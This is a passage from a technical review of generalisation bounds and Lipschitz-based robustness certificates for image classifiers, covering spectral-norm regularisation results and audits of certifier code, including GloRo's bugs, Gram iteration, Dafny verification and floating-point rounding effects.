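2. A single gradient step from zero on 1,000 examples gives weights proportional to the sum of each input times its label.
3. A new input then has a margin of about 1 from the signal, plus or minus 0.06 from the noise, so the classifier is right essentially every time.
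4. A training input has a margin of about 3, because its own noise is part of the weights and adds 2.
5. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the margins become 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier is wrong on all of them.

The reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as the original one. A uniform bound therefore has to allow for a classifier with 100% error on a typical sample and almost no error on new data, so it can't be much smaller than 1, even though the classifier's actual generalisation gap on the original set is close to zero.

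Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their argument also does not rule out stability bounds, which apply to one algorithm's output and need no guarantee for a whole hypothesis class.

### Small changes in training

The path norm did fairly well in both large comparisons, but more recent measurements suggest that it is unreliable too. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate, which barely affected test error. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and went up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets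 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sets grew.

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training label, falling slowly with momentum and rising with Adam. Adding random labels to the training data gave opposite trends at the two learning rates used with Adam.

Zhang and Louis give a theoretical reason to distrust measures that depend on the size of the weights. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. For these networks, they proved that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can give the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate. The weights in the second run can be orders of magnitude larger, so a measure that depends on their size can differ greatly between networks that make identical predictions.

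In experiments, a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data followed the test error as the dataset and the number of training images changed. But the bound doesn't use the trained weights, so it cannot explain why one way of training gives better results than another.

### The case for norm-based bounds

These failures don't contradict the theorems, which state only that the gap is small when the bound is small. Bounds far above 1 allow any gap, so the theorems don't imply that such bounds rank networks correctly. But bounds this large also don't explain why ordinary networks generalise.

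A better defence is that the product of norms is a poor estimate of the network's sensitivity near the data, which is what matters. Khromov and Singh found that, across network widths, slopes measured at the training images rose and fell with test loss, and they suggest reworking the bounds to use this local sensitivity. Proving such a bound would require showing that slopes measured on a sample also hold for new inputs.

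Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show when a norm can predict generalisation. If training finds the smallest weights w that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example is 1/‖w‖, so a small norm means that the classes are far apart. Rescaling the weights after training breaks this link, because it changes ‖w‖ but not the distances. The norm predicts generalisation only while training maintains the link. Ordinary deep networks have no such link, but 1-Lipschitz networks have one by construction, because their margins give lower bounds on the distances. The large comparisons tested ordinary networks, so they provide little evidence about constrained ones.

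### Adding a constraint

In a correlation study, a third factor can change both the sensitivity and the generalisation gap, as depth and dropout did in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training the same architecture on the same data with and without a constraint. If test accuracy is higher with the constraint, the constraint caused the improvement.

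Sensitivity may still matter for generalisation even if constraining it brings no improvement. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, and that ordinary training may already limit the same quantity.

Yoshida and Miyato (*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, 2017) added a penalty on the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix. They compared it with ordinary training and with weight decay, which penalises all the singular values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 training images each, and STL-10 has 5,000.

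| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
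| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty improved on ordinary training in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. Its advantage over weight decay was smaller. With large batches, the penalty was better by 0.8 to 2.6 points, but with batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better in both CIFAR-100 cases. The table has no error bars, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

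The penalty also acts only indirectly on the network's Lipschitz constant. Yoshida and Miyato penalise the spectral norm of each convolution's kernel reshaped into a matrix, but for a 3-by-3 kernel the norm of the convolution itself can be up to three times as large. The experiment therefore shows that shrinking these matrices' largest singular values helps. Lower sensitivity to the input is the most natural explanation, but the experiment does not establish it.

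They tested that explanation by measuring the slope of the loss with respect to the input. The slope on test images rose and fell with the generalisation gap. The slope on the DenseNet's training images shrank as the gap grew, because cross-entropy is nearly flat for examples classified correctly and confidently. The test-image result is less informative than it seems, because cross-entropy is steep for misclassified images, so a network with more test errors will tend to have steeper slopes for that reason alone.

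Their networks with the spectral penalty also generalised best despite having the sharpest curvature of the loss in the weights, which conflicts with the idea that flat minima generalise best. One reason is that a change of fixed size to the weights matters more when the weights are small. The sharpness measure that did best for Jiang and colleagues corrects for this by scaling each change to the size of the weight.

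Gouk, Frank and colleagues (*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, 2018) limited the Lipschitz constant during training instead of penalising it, and focused on non-Euclidean norms. Zhang and Louis cite this work and the spectral penalty as evidence that enforcing Lipschitz continuity often improves performance on new data. Khromov and Singh also found that explicit Lipschitz regularisation reduced the peak in test loss at intermediate network widths.

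Much tighter constraints reduce the gap without raising accuracy. In their experiment on fractions of CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues also trained an ordinary network, which overfitted badly. As they increased their parameter τ, which multiplies the scores and so equals 1/t, the validation accuracy of the 1-Lipschitz networks approached roughly that of the ordinary network. A small τ (a large t) kept the gap small but also limited accuracy. The certified networks in the previous section are also less accurate than good ordinary networks.

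## Audits of certificates: attacks, rounding and verified code

People who use a constrained network accept lower accuracy in return for its certificates, so the certificates need to be correct. A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that computes it uses rounded numbers and sometimes contains bugs.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the published code of GloRo certify predictions that an attacker can change. GloRo is a training method that adds an extra class for predictions without a certificate.

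The most damaging flaw is in the power iteration that estimates each layer's spectral norm. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are small, the 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length. With a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and the division brings it back only to 0.09 instead of 1. The vector keeps shrinking, and the final estimate of the norm is about 6% too low.

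An attacker can make this error much larger. Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, which they had trained without any robustness method. GloRo's code then computed a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Within that radius, they found perturbations that changed the prediction for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy on the 10,000-image test set was at most 13.2%.

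The code also mishandles ties. To find the runner-up, it removes every class whose score equals the top score, when it should remove only the predicted class. If all the scores are equal, no rival is left, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

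The last flaw comes from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest size that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies every prediction at every radius.

All three flaws require unusual weights or specially constructed inputs. On networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally with GloRo, GloRo's code certified almost the same share of images as their own sound program, so the flaws give little reason to doubt GloRo's published accuracies. They matter most to someone who uses GloRo's code to check a robustness claim about a network from an untrusted source.

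### How a low norm estimate inflates the radius

Even without bugs, power iteration underestimates the spectral norm because it approaches it from below. For the earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the first estimate was 5 and the true norm is 6.71. A margin of 1 then gives a certified radius of 0.141 with the estimate and 0.105 with the true norm. The first radius is 34% too large, just enough for the prediction to count as certified at 36/255.

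The errors multiply across layers, as the table shows for a network with ten layers like this one.

| Estimate of the norm | Excess radius, one layer | Excess radius, ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (first) | 34% | 1,790% |
| 6.67 (second) | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 6.7077 (third) | 0.007% | 0.07% |

Other matrices can need far more rounds. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) ran a test in which power iteration had not converged after 2,000 rounds (*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*). They also note that some methods run only one round to save time.

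### Bounding the norm from above

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues proposed, replaces W with WᵀW and repeats. After k rounds, its estimate is

(Σ σᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 2^(k+1),

where the sum runs over the singular values σ. The sum includes the largest singular value, so the estimate can never be below it, and the largest term dominates as p grows. An orthogonal matrix with 1,000 rows has 1,000 singular values of 1, so the estimate starts at 31.6, but after 11 rounds it is only 0.17% too high. In the test that defeated power iteration, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds.

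Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices. The entries grow so quickly that the program must rescale them in every round and undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. For convolutions, the theorem assumes the image wraps around at its edges. Most convolutional networks pad the edges with constants instead, and Delattre and colleagues treat that case as an approximation.

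### A certifier with machine-checked code

Tobler and colleagues built their own certifier around Gram iteration and wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a specification for every possible input. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies a prediction at a radius, every input within that radius gets the same prediction.

One part of the program runs once per network and computes a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes. The bound is the product of the norms of all the layers before the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. The other part compares each prediction's margins with these bounds. All the arithmetic uses exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, the program truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds back an upper bound on the part it discards. It computes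 square roots by Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. For the square root of 45, starting from 45, the method gives 23, 12.48, 8.04, 6.82 and 6.709.

The proof assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms, all textbook facts. Users also have to trust Dafny. The table gives results, in per cent, for three fully connected networks trained with GloRo. The certified shares include wrong predictions.

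| Dataset and radius | Accuracy | Certified, GloRo's code | Certified, verified code | Certified and correct, verified code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.76 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.70 | 83.65 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.42 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

Verification therefore reduced the share of certified predictions by at most 0.3 points, and checking each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The main limitation is that the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The best unverified CIFAR-10 result that Tobler and colleagues cite, 78.1%, is more than twice theirs.

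### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but deployed networks round after every operation. A rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two arbitrarily close inputs can give outputs a fixed distance apart. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns 0.0049 into 0 and 0.0051 into 0.01.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026), one of the verified program's designers, tested whether this makes its certificates false. On the same three datasets, his search found 30 certified inputs for each network whose prediction changed within the certified radius. With 32-bit numbers, those radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary images found no false certificates at the radii in the table above.

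Murray then exaggerated the rounding in the MNIST network by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses small differences before the subtraction. The altered network had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed some.

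A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding error, because the error does not shrink with the distance between inputs. Murray's new certifier bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the margin to cover this movement as well. It rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. It lost few valid certificates on most networks. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but shrank when he measured the rounding errors before deployment. The certifier also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

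The Rocq proof assistant checked Murray's theorems, but the Python program that applies them is unverified. The Dafny program is verified but ignores rounding in the network, so neither certifier has both verified code and protection against rounding errors.

### Layers that are only nearly 1-Lipschitz

When a network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, the certificate takes the constant to be 1, so an error in any layer carries over directly to the radius. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) tested published designs for *Orthogonium*, a software library of such layers, and found that the original Householder activation had a Lipschitz constant of √2. This activation reflects pairs of values across a learned line, much as MaxMin swaps them, but its formula lacked a factor of 1/√2. In a network with ten such activations, the radius could be up to 32 times too large.

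Their tests accept a layer if its singular values are within a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. With 50 layers at the upper limit of 1.005, the radius could be up to 28% too large. For activations and residual blocks, the tests measure slopes at sampled inputs, so they can find a violation but cannot rule one out.

Truncated orthogonalisation causes a much smaller error in LipNeXt. When its optimiser stops the exponential series at the squared term, the update rotates vectors but also lengthens them slightly, by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4) for a rotation by an angle θ. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the optimiser stops there only at angles up to 0.035, where the factor is 1.0000002. A thousand updates at that angle would raise the norm by 0.02%, and the reset at the end of each epoch removes the error.

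Low-precision arithmetic could matter more. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times as coarsely as the more common float16. When Murray ran his three small networks in float16, the false certificates had radii between 0.0004 and 0.009. If these radii grow in proportion to the rounding, the same networks would produce false certificates at radii up to about 0.07 in bfloat16, half the smallest benchmark radius. This is a rough extrapolation to a very different architecture, but Hu and colleagues give no rounding-error bound that would settle the question.

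### Comparing certificates with attacks

An attack can show that a certificate is false, or how much valid certificates may understate a network's robustness. In the MNIST network with verified certificates, the strongest attacks failed to change the prediction on 97.46% of images at radius 0.3, while the program certified 95.74%, a gap of 1.72 points.

GloRo training keeps this network's Lipschitz constant low without fixing it at 1. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks at different temperatures, and the gap was similarly narrow only when training favoured wide margins. Where the gap is wide, the network may be less steep near the test images than its Lipschitz bound allows.

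If accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy, the certificates must be wrong, as in the GloRo demonstration. Attacks are therefore an easy check on any new certifier, including one with a proof on paper. Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt, so its certified accuracies lack this check.

### What a correct certificate leaves open

A certificate can be correct even when the prediction it covers is wrong. In Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 46.12% of test images had a certificate, but only 35.95% both had a certificate and were classified correctly, so more than a fifth of the certificates were for wrong predictions.

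The certificate also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Turning a 5-by-5 patch of a colour image from black to white changes 75 values by 1, a Euclidean distance of 8.7. This is more than 60 times the smallest benchmark radius, though a person would usually still recognise the object. Moving or rotating an image can produce even larger distances. Shifting a 32-by-32 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values by 1, a distance of 55.

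Certificates remain valid on new kinds of data, such as photographs from a new camera, because each certificate depends only on the network's weights and the input. But the certified robust accuracy measured on the old test set may no longer apply, since the network may make more mistakes or have narrower margins on the new photographs.

Within its radius, though, a sound certificate holds against every perturbation, including those from future attacks, even if the attacker knows all the weights. Testing against known attacks cannot establish this, and Brau and colleagues note that better attacks have repeatedly weakened defences that had no guarantee. For rotations, covered patches and other changes outside the radius, such testing is still the main evidence.
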